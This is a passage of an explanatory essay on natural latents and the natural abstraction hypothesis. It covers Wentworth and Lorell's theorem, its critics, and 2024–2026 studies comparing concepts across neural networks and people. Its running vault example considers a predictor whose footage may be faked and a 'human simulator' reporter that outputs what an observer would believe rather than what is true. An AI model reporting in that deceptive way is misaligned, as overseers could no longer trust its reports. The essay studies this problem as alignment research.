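### When the machine predicts better

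The owner wants to question the predictor because it has information she lacks, so their probabilities for some observables will differ. Suppose X₁ is the camera footage and X₂ is the reading on a scale under the pedestal. The owner is certain that the footage and the scale will always agree about whether the diamond is there. The predictor assigns a 90% probability to both indicating a diamond, 9% to neither indicating one, and 1% to faked footage showing a diamond while the scale indicates an empty pedestal.

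In the owner's model, we can work out "the diamond is there" from either observable. In the predictor's model, "the camera shows a diamond" and "the scale registers a diamond" are two different variables. Each leaves less than 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the other on average, so they look almost interchangeable by that measure. They differ only when someone has faked the picture, which is when the owner most needs the right variable.

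Wentworth and Lorell prove bounds that allow small errors in mediation and redundancy, but they acknowledge that their results can fail when Alice's and Bob's predictions differ slightly. One reason is that an unlikely event can affect a lot of information. If Bob gives a 1% probability to an event that would scramble 1,000 bits of a latent, that possibility adds about 10 bits to his average uncertainty. Another version of the theory, which uses the lengths of computer programs instead of probabilities, tolerates such disagreements better.

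Alice and Bob don't need to agree about everything, though. The owner could choose observables that she predicts as well as the machine does, such as how a stone reflects light in ordinary footage. The theorem would then apply to her natural latents over those observables, but it wouldn't determine how to extend them to tampered footage.

She might also agree with the machine on a forecast before it gathers more evidence. Its latents would still determine her natural latent, so she could get the answer from them without seeing the new evidence. This helps only if the agreed forecast already allowed for tampering. Wentworth and Lorell also expect such updates to run into the problem with small disagreements.

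Agreement doesn't imply accuracy either. The theorem requires the observables to be independent given the latent in each model, not in the world. If Alice and Bob made the same mistaken predictions, they could share a natural latent that didn't correspond to any real division. Lewis's natural properties don't depend in this way on what anyone expects.

### Two descriptions of two particles

Chan and colleagues objected that Wentworth's definitions depend on which variables we use to describe a system. They gave the example of two particles that are always on the same side of a dividing point. We can specify either the position of each particle or their midpoint and the distance between them, and physicists use both descriptions.

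A version with whole numbers shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the particles are either both to the right of zero, at positions 1 or 2, or both to the left, at −1 or −2. All eight arrangements are equally likely. These are the four on the right:

| First particle | Second particle | Midpoint | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
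| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The four on the left have the same numbers with the signs reversed.

If the observables are the two positions, the natural latent is which side the particles are on. We can work out the side from either position, and once we know it, the positions are independent. If the observables are instead the midpoint and the difference, the natural latent is whether the particles are in the same place. We can work this out from either observable, because the midpoint is a whole number and the difference is zero exactly when the particles are in the same place. Each latent carries one bit, and the two latents are independent. Alice and Bob could therefore agree about every arrangement of the particles, each use an exact natural latent, and still have no translation between their latents.

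Wentworth answered that there is a strongly preferred way to divide the universe into variables, because causes act locally. He argued that it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space, and that no learner would receive sense data in that form. One of the critics replied that it is reasonable to describe even a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, although this mixes all their positions. The critic added that a series of small local changes of description could add up to one that mixes everything.

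Lewis had a similar problem because the length of a definition depends on which properties it starts from. He solved it by starting from physics. Wentworth's reply also relies on some descriptions being better than others before anyone looks for a latent. In the vault, the owner and the predictor receive the footage in the same frames, which gives them a shared starting point. But they could still group those frames by time or by part of the picture, and the resulting latents might differ.

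### Which value means "yes"

If S is a natural latent, so is its opposite, since anyone who knows one knows the other. The theorem therefore fixes how Alice's latent divides the possible cases, but not which word goes with which value. If "yes" and "no" are equally common and the observables are symmetrical, Bob could swap her two answers and be unable to detect the mistake from the probabilities.

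One shared example is enough to correct this. If Alice and Bob look at the same case and she says "yes", he knows which value she means. For a latent with eight values, there are 40,320 ways to match the labels, but seven examples with different values leave only one. Fewer examples may be enough if some values occur more often than others.

This is much easier than the problem Putnam raised, because Alice and Bob can already identify the same observables. Putnam would ask what makes Bob's "X₁" refer to the same thing as Alice's. The theorem doesn't explain this, because it assumes that the two refer to the same thing.

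Alice and Bob also have to work out which latent each word refers to. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people who want to communicate could look for natural latents and name them, but they accept that discovering which existing words refer to natural latents is hard and has yet to be done.

### A translation nobody can carry out

Suppose Alice's latent is the smaller of two prime numbers, each 300 digits long, and Bob's is their product. Only one pair of primes has that product, so H(A | B) is zero. But nobody knows how to find the primes in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Chan and colleagues made the same point using functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even when the input and output contain exactly the same information.

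The post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* warns that it defines one variable determining another only in terms of entropy, which may not imply determination in any other sense. Low entropy does mean that some rule can guess the second variable well from the first. If 0.1 bits of uncertainty remain, the best guess is wrong at most 5% of the time. But the rule may still be impossible to find or too slow to use.

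Finding the translation could take very many examples. A latent of 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion possible values. If the translation follows no pattern, Alice needs a labelled case for every value that occurs. If it follows a pattern, she has to find the right one using only the cases she can check, and the human simulator also fits those cases.

In 2023, Wentworth agreed entirely with Chan and colleagues about this gap, and said he had spent the past month mainly on how learners encode abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell's later theorem still concerns only information. They expect that learners tend to store natural latents, which would probably make translation much simpler, but that is a claim about how learners work and needs its own evidence.

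### Concepts without a guarantee

Even without Alice's guarantee, a concept may translate into a particular machine. If Bob knows only the second town's weather, he will be wrong about "it rained in the first town" on one day in ten, but if he keeps a record of both towns, he can translate it perfectly. Real machines aren't chosen to make translation difficult, and one trained on human data may well share many of people's less natural concepts. Engineers who can inspect such a machine might find those concepts in it without any theorem.

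The guarantee also covers more concepts than the name "natural latent" suggests. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's latent fully explains the connection between the observables. Without this assumption, redundancy alone is enough, so the guarantee covers coarse concepts such as "the gas is hotter than 50°C". Many human words probably leave out a great deal in the same way, so it is often more useful to ask whether we could learn from either of two separate parts of the world whether a word applies.

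The guarantee doesn't cover predictors whose latents leave much of the connection between the observables unexplained. Such latents may omit what Alice's word refers to.

### Finite distances and missing experiments

Chan and colleagues published their review in March 2023, nine months before Wentworth and Lorell introduced natural latents, so some of their criticisms were about earlier results. The Telephone Theorem, for example, is about unlimited distances, but most things people name matter only over moderate distances. Wentworth accepted this criticism and later said the finite case had been harder than he expected.

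The theorem about natural latents resolves much of this objection, since it applies to any two observables and its bounds don't require an infinite distance. It doesn't settle another question the critics raised, which is whether abstractions come in clearly separate levels or blend gradually into one another as the distance grows.

They also worried that there had been no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. Wentworth replied that he had run some fairly simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits. He said he wanted to find the right theory quickly, so he ran experiments when they helped him decide what to believe, not to convince other people. Chan and colleagues thought that researchers who study the insides of neural networks were already making progress on whether learners converge, without needing the theory.

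The same disagreement extended to proofs. Wentworth had been content with sketches because he thought making an idea precise before finding the right form for it was a waste of effort. Chan and colleagues published the first full proof of the Telephone Theorem about a year and a half after his sketch. They warned that readers could easily mistake his informal arguments for established results.

Later events gave some support to both sides. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred and Jeremy describe studying the proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* for practice, hoping to improve its bound. They took about 20 hours to find the invalid step, even though the proof had already appeared with its steps written out. The error did not refute the conjecture itself.

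### A game with two players

Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that learners who share abstractions do so almost entirely because they are alike. A learner with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and someone who has never come across a laptop won't have a concept of one. To share abstractions, learners also need similar goals and similar limits on memory and computing power. If the natural abstraction hypothesis applies only to learners that are alike in all these ways, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical learners form identical concepts.

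Harwood's clearest example is an imaginary game on a six-by-six board whose squares start out black or white at random. A player moves a cursor around the board and can change the colour of the square beneath it. Player A wants the top half black and the bottom half white. Player B wants the rim white and the inner four-by-four square black. With plenty of memory, either player could store a separate rule for each square. But if training favours short programs, A should come to use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B "rim" and "middle". The players see the same board and have the same abilities, but their different goals give them different concepts.

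In the discussion below the post, Wentworth agreed that learners need similar surroundings. He thought they could converge on the same concepts despite having different senses, if they were capable enough. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but found both concepts useful as their abilities grew. He also thought learners could have different goals and limits, and said that a failure to converge across these would be one of the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis. But he thought the goals and surroundings must reward fairly general abilities, and the learner must acquire them.

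He thinks a narrow or weak learner uses only some of the natural abstractions in its environment, while a highly capable one needs almost all of them. A learner can reason without them, but its reasoning will then either take a great deal of computation or be wrong.

Harwood's game is a weaker counterexample to the later mathematics than it seems. The squares get their colours at random, so no part of the starting board helps predict any other, and there is nothing for a natural latent to summarise. The players' concepts come entirely from the scoring rules. But on a finished board, 18 of the 36 squares have different colours depending on whether A or B was playing, so any one of them reveals who played. The player's identity is then a natural latent over any two of those squares. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that if A and B shared a board, each would have to predict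 the other's moves, and so would have a reason to learn the other's concepts.

But many ordinary words resemble "top half". "Weed" groups plants by what gardeners want to get rid of. A machine that predicts what gardeners do has a use for that concept, but one that predicts only how plants grow may not. Harwood makes a similar point about honeybees, which use a dance to tell each other how far away the flowers are. People can understand the dance, but only because some of them wanted to and spent years studying it.

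Wentworth's appeal to general ability also makes the hypothesis harder to test, since a defender can always say of two learners with different concepts that one wasn't capable enough. His claim that natural abstractions are discrete is easier to test, because it implies that even weak learners shouldn't use concepts spread over a continuous range.

### Whether temperature depends on the observer

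Wentworth's favourite example is a gas. In 2025, he wrote that its energy, volume and number of particles contain everything that could help any observer, whether human, alien or superintelligent, predict its motion more than a fairly short time ahead. Some critics reply that such summaries depend on coarse-graining, which means dividing a system's possible states into cells and treating all the states in a cell as the same.

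Physicists calculate the entropy of a gas by counting the exact states compatible with its overall condition. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many such states, and physicists group them into cells and count the cells. Classical physics doesn't fix the size of the cells. The critics argue that someone with different interests or instruments could divide the states differently and arrive at different summaries. They add that entropy calculated from the exact probabilities, without any cells, never increases, so even the familiar increase in entropy would depend on our choice of description.

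The size of the cells makes less difference than this suggests. Halving the width of every cell in all three directions of position and all three of velocity gives each molecule 64 times as many cells. This adds 6 bits per molecule to the entropy, whether the gas is hot or cold. Temperature depends on how the entropy changes as the gas gains energy, so the cell size doesn't affect it.

The critics also point out that temperature has no single physical basis. In a simple gas it reflects the average energy of the molecules' motion, but the light inside a hot oven also has a temperature, and light contains no molecules. This is a problem for identifying temperature with one microscopic property, but not for natural latents, because redundancy allows a different rule for each observable. We can work out the oven's temperature from the air in one way and from the light in another, and get the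 same answer.

The choice of regions matters more, as with the two gases on either side of a piston, and so does the choice of times. The air near a radiator and the air near a window have different temperatures, but an hour after someone turns off the heating, the whole room may be at the same temperature.

Whether temperature is useful as a summary also depends on what the observer knows. Someone who knew the exact position and velocity of every molecule would have no uncertainty about either region, and so wouldn't need temperature to link them. Chaos prevents any realistic observer from knowing this much, so temperature can still be the same summary for people, aliens and machines.

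A gas at equilibrium is also an unusually favourable example, because almost nothing besides temperature connects its distant regions. A vault full of locks, sensors and moving parts is far from equilibrium, and its parts can remain connected in many ways at once. The success of temperature as a summary of the gas therefore gives little reason to expect an equally simple summary of the vault.

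## 2024 to 2026: Measurements of whether different learners form the same concepts

The theorem on natural latents gives conditions under which one model's variables determine another's. Only experiments can show whether real learners store such variables and whether they store them in a usable form. Since 2024, researchers have compared dozens of neural networks with one another and with people.

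The results bear on three claims that people often confuse: that models resemble one another, that models resemble people, and that a given human word has one counterpart inside a model. Any of these can be true without the others. Two networks that learned only from radio signals might match each other perfectly and have nothing like human concepts. A network might sort objects much as people do and still have several variables that fit the word "diamond". The owner of the vault needs the word "diamond" to have one counterpart, but most of the evidence is about whether models resemble one another.

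### Counting shared neighbours

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. (Wentworth used the same word for a rule that picks a concept out of a model.) We can compare two networks by checking which inputs have similar embeddings in each. We can't compare the numbers themselves across networks, because the lists may have different lengths and nothing makes the fifth number in one correspond to the fifth in the other.

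Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared vision models with language models using photographs and captions from Wikipedia. For a photograph of a diamond ring, a vision model's embeddings give the ten nearest of the other photographs, and a language model's embeddings give the ten captions nearest to the ring's caption. If three of those captions belong to three of those photographs, the ring's score is 0.3. The overall score is the average over all the photographs, and a score of 1 would mean that the two models always have the same neighbours.

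They first compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training data and training task. The models that did best on a standard collection of visual tasks had similar neighbours, while the weaker models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models trained only on text. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

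The highest agreement between vision and language models was about 0.16. In a set of 1,024 captioned photographs, this means that the two models shared, on average, about 1.6 of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between this score and full agreement is noise or a sign of major differences.

Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they called "platonic" after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. They argued that this happens because fewer representations do well on many tasks than on a few, larger networks can come closer to the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. Their proposal resembles Wentworth's claim of convergence, but they measure whole representations rather than single concepts.

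They also proved convergence in an idealised world where each event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and either is enough to identify the event. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data, the similarity such a network assigns to two events *a* and *b* approaches, up to a constant,

K(*a*, *b*) = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))],

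where P(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the events occur close together. If each event has a probability of 1% and they occur together with a probability of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.001/0.0001 = 10. Images and sentences give the same ratio, because each event has one of each, so both networks learn the same similarities.

Real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, and no photograph shows that someone believes in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that their proof doesn't cover such cases. When they used longer captions, agreement between vision and language models increased, as one would expect if missing information explained part of their disagreement.

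### Correcting the scores for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons why unrelated networks can appear similar. Some similarity measures give a positive score even to random numbers, and this score increases with the length of the embeddings. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. If the networks have 24 and 32 layers, that is the best of 768 comparisons, so it may be high by chance. More capable networks tend to have longer embeddings and more layers, so raw scores could rise with capability even if the networks were not converging.

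To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each photograph had a random one, then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times gives a threshold τ that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time. They then replaced the original score *s* with

(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ),

or with zero if *s* was below the threshold. For example, if *s* is 0.30 and τ is 0.20, the corrected score is 0.10/0.80 = 0.125.

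They applied the correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. One common measure compares the similarities among all the examples at once. Its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For the count of shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models therefore match vision models more closely on which examples are neighbours, but there is little evidence that the overall arrangement converges.

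The distances also differed between models, even for close neighbours. Two models might both place sapphires next to diamonds, but at different distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes a further test on 204 pairs, with 500 shuffles for each, and its subtitle, "Structure over Geometry", expresses the same conclusion.

### Fifteen million photographs

Two models may agree on which images are most similar only because the set of images is small. For example, if a set of 1,024 photographs contains only a few pictures of jewellery, both models may place a diamond ring near the other jewellery because everything else is a train, a politician or a church. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by looking for neighbours in much larger sets.

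| Comparison | Set searched for neighbours | Average share of ten neighbours in common |
|---|---|---|
| Vision model and language model | 1,024 | 0.135 |
| Vision model and language model | 15 million | 0.008 |
| Two vision models or two language models | 1 million and 15 million | 0.35 to 0.62 |

With 15 million candidates, the vision model and the language model share fewer than one in a hundred neighbours. Two sensible ways of finding similar things can produce different neighbours. For example, a vision model may match a photograph of a car with other cars in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with captions about the same make of car.

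When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the set as an item's neighbours, instead of the nearest ten items, the agreement between vision and language stayed about the same however large the set was. The models therefore agree on broad categories and disagree on finer distinctions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) correctly objects that the fall in the ten-neighbour score is at least partly an effect of scale, because the ten nearest items in a larger set are closer to the original, which makes the test stricter. But scale alone can't explain why vision and language models agree so much less than two vision models, which still share at least a third of their neighbours on the stricter test.

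Short captions can't fully explain why vision models agree less with language models than with each other. Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for a set of photographs in labelled categories, then compared how each model ranked all pairs of photographs by similarity. Agreement between vision and language models stopped improving once captions reached about 100 to 250 words, at only 51 to 58% of the agreement between vision models.

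Researchers also disagree about whether language models will continue to become more like vision models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the recent ones no longer followed this trend when they measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough, but that agreement between vision and language models remains far below agreement between models that learn from the same kind of data.

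Broad agreement between vision and language models is of limited use to the owner of the vault. It suggests that very different models will separate gemstones from cars, but she needs a variable that separates her diamond from a replica, which is a much finer distinction than those on which the models agree.

### Translation without shared examples

All of these comparisons start with matched examples, such as a photograph and its caption. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to translate embeddings between models without matched examples. They embedded a million short passages with one text model and a million different passages with another. Their translator received only the two sets of embeddings, without the passages they came from.

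The translator converts embeddings from both models into a common form and back. A second network is trained to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, while the translator is trained to produce embeddings that the second network classifies as genuine. The translator is also trained to recover roughly the original embedding after translating it into the other model's embedding space and back, and to keep passages close together if they were close before translation.

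To test the result, Jha and colleagues gave both models the same new passages, in batches of 8,192. They translated each passage's embedding from the first model and checked whether the nearest of the second model's embeddings belonged to the same passage. For models built on different base networks, it did 82 to 100% of the time. Without translation, the success rate was about zero.

This result bears on how Alice and Bob could decide which value means "yes" without a shared example. That problem arises only if the observables are symmetrical, and the embeddings of a million passages apparently have so few symmetries that their internal pattern nearly determines the correct matching. But this doesn't answer Putnam's argument, because the test relies on the assumption that both models received the same language.

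The method also has limits that matter for the vault. All five text models in the main test learned from ordinary text, and the passages for both piles came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. When Jha and colleagues applied the translators to medical records, the success rate for models with different base networks fell to between 1% and 60%. Translating from the text models into CLIP, a model that learned from images and captions together, worked at most 35% of the time, and almost never for two of the five models. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times from different random starting points and kept the best result.

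Even a perfect translator of this kind would match whole passages rather than single concepts. It could find the embedding in Bob's model for "the diamond is in the vault" without identifying which part of that embedding represents the diamond.

### The same distances with different variables

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a theorem about when separately trained models must agree. If two kinds of data show the same world, and training treats two inputs as related whenever they come from related states of that world, then the best representations for both kinds of data are the same except for a rotation. The paper also suggests that the training method matters more than model size. A model with 109 million parameters trained this way agreed more closely with vision models than language models 660 times larger did.

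A rotation keeps every distance and every neighbour the same, but it can change what each number in an embedding stands for. Suppose that Alice's model describes materials by their hardness and shininess, and that Bob's model is the same except for a rotation:

| Material | Alice: hardness | Alice: shininess | Bob: first number | Bob: second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
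| Glass | 1 | 3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Dull steel | 4 | 0 | 3.2 | −2.4 |

In both models, diamond is 3 units from both glass and steel, so a test that compares neighbours or distances would give the models a perfect score. But neither of Bob's numbers is hardness, because diamond and steel are equally hard but differ on both numbers.

Bob's model does contain the information. If his numbers are *u* and *v*, hardness is 0.8*u* − 0.6*v*, which gives 4 for diamond, 1 for glass and 4 for steel. But the distances give no reason to choose this combination over 0.7*u* − 0.7*v* or any other, just as a learner might track any mixture of the gear's speed and temperature. So even complete agreement between two representations wouldn't show that each human word has its own variable in both.

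### Whether autoencoders find the same features

Engineers hope that some combinations are special because the network uses only a few of them at a time. A sparse autoencoder looks for such combinations by learning a long list of directions, called features, and describing each internal state of the network as a sum of a few of them. Many features have a clear meaning, such as percentage signs or adverbs of frequency. If the list were the list of concepts the network uses, we could look for "diamond" in it.

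Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether an autoencoder learns the same features each time it is trained. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same network with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched the features of the two autoencoders to maximize the overall similarity of the pairs. They counted a feature as shared if the vector that detects it and the vector that writes it each pointed in a similar direction to the matching feature's vector (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction).

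The two autoencoders shared 42% of about 32,000 features for Pythia, a small language model, and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B, a larger one. Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature paired with it in another autoencoder responded to fragments of longer words.

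These autoencoders disagreed about the same network, so the disagreement comes from the tool and doesn't show that networks lack common concepts. But an engineer who finds a feature that looks like "diamond" can't assume it is the only such feature, or that the network treats it as a unit.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with about 16,000 features, on GPT-2, an older language model. On average, a feature reappeared in another autoencoder about 75% of the time. Most features reappeared almost always, a smaller group almost never, and few were in between. The 75% doesn't contradict the earlier figures, because they used a different network and a shorter list of features, and compared only the part of the autoencoder that writes each feature.

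Removing the features that kept reappearing damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing the unstable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their being active less often. The unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader groups of meanings. We would expect this if widely useful summaries were easier to find again. A simpler possible explanation is that an autoencoder gets more training examples of features that are active more often.

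The unstable features from one autoencoder together covered nearly the same region of GPT-2's internal states as those from another, although the individual directions differed. In the example, two autoencoders would both find the plane that contains hardness and shininess, but with different axes. Researchers may therefore be able to locate a group of related concepts reliably before they can say which direction corresponds to which word.

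Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether features have similar relations to one another in different language models. They paired each feature in one model with the feature in another whose activity on the same text was most similar, then compared the distances among the paired features in each model. In the middle layers, the arrangements were much more alike than with random pairs. However, they kept only pairs that responded strongly to at least one word in common, and the main comparisons were between close relatives, such as two versions of Google's Gemma. The result shows that matching features are arranged similarly in such models, but it doesn't measure how many features have a match.

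### Human categories and typical members

Psychologists in the 1970s asked people which things belong to categories such as "bird" and "furniture", and how good an example each thing is. A robin is a very typical bird, for instance, and a squash is a poor example of a fruit. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) combined three of these studies, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared the results with the embeddings of more than 40 language models.

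The researchers sorted each model's embeddings into clusters of nearby items, using as many clusters as there were human categories. They then measured how well the clusters matched the categories, on a scale where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Every model did better than chance. The average was about 0.45 for embeddings of single words without context, and about 0.55 for the best layer of each model. The second figure is somewhat inflated by choosing the best layer.

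The largest models did not score highest. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million adjustable numbers, scored 0.60 and did at least as well as models a hundred times its size. Two even older methods that only record which words occur near one another came close to the best scores of modern models. We would expect more capable models to have a clear advantage if human-like categories required a detailed model of the world, so these results suggest that much of the human grouping is already present in simple patterns of word use.

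The models did much worse on typicality. For most of them, the correlation between people's ratings and the position of an item's embedding relative to its category was below 0.2. So a model may separate birds from furniture without placing robins nearer than penguins to the centre of "bird". On Wentworth's account, a concept should capture its central cases best. The weak correlations count against the idea that these embeddings contain the human concept in full. But this comparison used embeddings of isolated words, and a model might represent typicality in some other way.

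Shani and colleagues also concluded that models compress information more efficiently than people do but preserve less meaning. Their measure is the sum of the number of bits needed to identify an item's cluster and the spread of the embeddings within each cluster. A larger spread counts as a greater loss of information. But the spread is measured between the model's own embeddings, and the clustering method is designed to minimize it, so human categories were likely to score worse whatever the reason people have them. The result is therefore weak evidence about how people and models differ.

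Colour is a clearer example of resemblance. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near one another in photographs, and separately by how language models represent colour words. Both arrangements roughly matched how similar people judge colours to be. The match depends partly on human vision, though, because people choose colour words by what they see, and engineers design cameras to record the colours people can distinguish.

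A machine may also have useful concepts that people lack. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human at chess by playing only against itself. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from its network that seemed to be missing from human play. Four leading grandmasters studied positions that illustrated the concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, and then did better on new positions of the same kind.

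This supports Wentworth's suggestion that people would recognise an unfamiliar natural abstraction when they saw it. The evidence is limited because it comes from four exceptional players, and Schut and colleagues selected concepts that seemed teachable. AlphaZero may have other concepts that no grandmaster could learn. A player could also learn to find the right move in such positions without having AlphaZero's concept, by using another rule that works equally well there.

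### From a word to an internal variable

To find a word's counterpart in a model, we could look for the internal states that lead the model to use the word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) presents a method of this kind, called the "Jacobian lens". According to the blog post *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the method measures how each internal activation affects what the model later outputs, averaged over many contexts, to find the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize".

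The title refers to a theory of the brain according to which a small part of what the brain processes becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while the rest stays automatic. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the reported counterpart in a language model as a set of representations in a band of its middle layers.

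This is better evidence about words than a comparison of neighbours, because it traces a causal path from an internal state to the word. If changing a combination of activations makes the model more likely to say "diamond", that combination plays some part in how the model uses the word, whereas a feature that is merely active whenever diamonds come up may not.

However, a causal path to the word "diamond" doesn't show what the word refers to. A language model must track what people believe as well as what is true to predict what a deceived character in a story will say. Both "the diamond is there" and "an observer would believe that the diamond is there" can lead it to output the word, so the human simulator also has a causal path to it.

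Averaging over contexts could also blend two of the model's variables into one, which would then look like the only counterpart of a word. Suppose that the presence of the diamond adds 3 units on average to the model's tendency to say "diamond", and that an observer's belief that it is there adds 1. A lens that averaged these effects would find a single combination with a value of 4 when both hold and 0 when neither does. If a thief had taken the diamond and faked the picture, the combination would equal 1, which is neither a clear yes nor a clear no.

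A direct test would use stories or videos in which the two variables differ. Researchers could change each variable separately inside the model and see how its answers change. This would show which variable controls the model's use of the word, but the owner would still have to decide whether she means that variable. In the vault, the predictor outputs only video, so the lens could not trace anything until someone attached a reporter.

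### Whether shared data explains the agreement

Most of these models learned from text that people wrote or photographs that people took, usually of things they found interesting and placed near the middle of the frame. The models might therefore agree because they all copy human categories, rather than because the structure of the world leads different learners to those categories. Koepke and colleagues describe the broad agreement between vision and language as "expected from overlapping internet data", though their main experiments don't test this explanation separately.

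The shared-data explanation fits several results. The simplest records of word use already contain much of the human grouping. Jha and colleagues' translators work best on text similar to their training data. Models trained on the same kind of data agree with one another far more than vision models agree with language models. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that perform and reason like people, and keep the designs that succeed. This could produce agreement even if other kinds of intelligence were possible.

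Shared human data explains other results less well. Artificial networks and animals' visual systems both have detectors for edges at particular angles, though animals don't learn to see from internet data. AlphaZero trained without human games, yet grandmasters could learn something from its concepts. But edges are far simpler than diamonds, and chess is a limited domain whose rules people invented, so neither case shows that a learner without human data would form most of the concepts people have names for.

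The two explanations can also both be true. People may write so much about trees because trees are a natural abstraction, in which case a model that copies human categories acquires natural ones indirectly. Researchers therefore can't determine which explanation is right from even strong agreement among models that learn from human data. To separate the explanations, they would have to change the structure of the world while keeping the human influence on the data fixed, and vice versa.

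They could do this in a simulated world of coloured blocks, where certain blocks stick together and move as a group in one version and move independently in the other. One learner receives images from a camera that moves at random, and another receives only distances from a kind of sonar. Neither receives any text, and nobody chooses what they observe. A second pair of learners, with the same two sensors, also receives human descriptions that sort the blocks into teams unrelated to how the blocks look or move.

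| What the learners receive | If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right | If shared human data explains all agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks that move in groups, no descriptions | Both learners form a variable for each group | No agreement on groups beyond chance |
| Blocks that move independently, no descriptions | Neither learner forms such variables | No agreement on groups beyond chance |
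| Blocks that move in groups, with descriptions of arbitrary teams | Both learners represent the groups, and perhaps the teams as well | Both learners represent the teams but not the groups |

The first row matters most because the two explanations predict opposite results there. The second row is a control for designs that favour groups whatever the data contain. Researchers would also have to use networks of very different designs, include untrained networks for comparison, and correct the scores for chance. Besides counting shared neighbours, they would have to find a variable for each group and check that changing it changes the learner's predictions for every block in the group and for no others.

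Researchers could then ask people to watch the blocks and name what they see, which would test human-compatibility as well as convergence. People would probably name the groups, since human vision tends to treat things that move together as one object. If the learners had formed the same groups without any human data, this would be much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than another comparison of models trained on internet data. To learn anything about the vault, researchers would also need to replace one group with a copy partway through and check whether the learners' variables distinguish the copy from the original.

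## Both criteria applied to the word "diamond"

Experiments on learners can show which variables a machine has, but not which of them the vault's owner means by "diamond". Lewis's naturalness and the natural latent conditions could each help her narrow the choice. They measure different things, so they sometimes favour different candidates.

### A ranking and a test

| | Lewis's naturalness | Natural latents |
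|---|---|---|
| What makes something natural | A short definition in terms of fundamental physics | Mediation and redundancy, given someone's probabilities for chosen observables |
| Connection with reference | Helps to make a word refer to one thing and not another | None directly; gives a reason to expect that other learners have the same concept |
| Degrees | A ranking of everything | A pass or a fail, with an error in bits for near misses |
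| Whether we can compute it | Not for everyday things | Yes for small probability tables, not directly for a large predictor |

Diamond does well on both criteria. It consists of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others at the corners of a tetrahedron, and this definition is short for an everyday thing. The same structure makes a stone hard, fixes its density and lets it conduct heat very well, so one measurement of a stone helps to predict others. The going price of a one-carat diamond is close to a natural latent but is not very natural in Lewis's sense. Two dealers in the same market quote nearly the same price, so we can estimate it from either quote, but a definition in terms of physics would be long because it would have to cover dealers, buyers and money.

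Different evidence bears on each idea. If every machine tested had a variable for the price of diamonds and none had one for their crystal structure, that would be strong evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, but Lewis could still hold that "diamond" refers to the crystal. Conversely, the theorem on natural latents would still be true even if naturalness had no influence on reference.

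There may be an indirect connection, though. If people mostly keep track of natural latents and invent words for what they keep track of, many words will refer to natural latents because speakers had them in mind. Chalmers finds influence through speakers' thoughts more plausible than influence that bypasses those thoughts.

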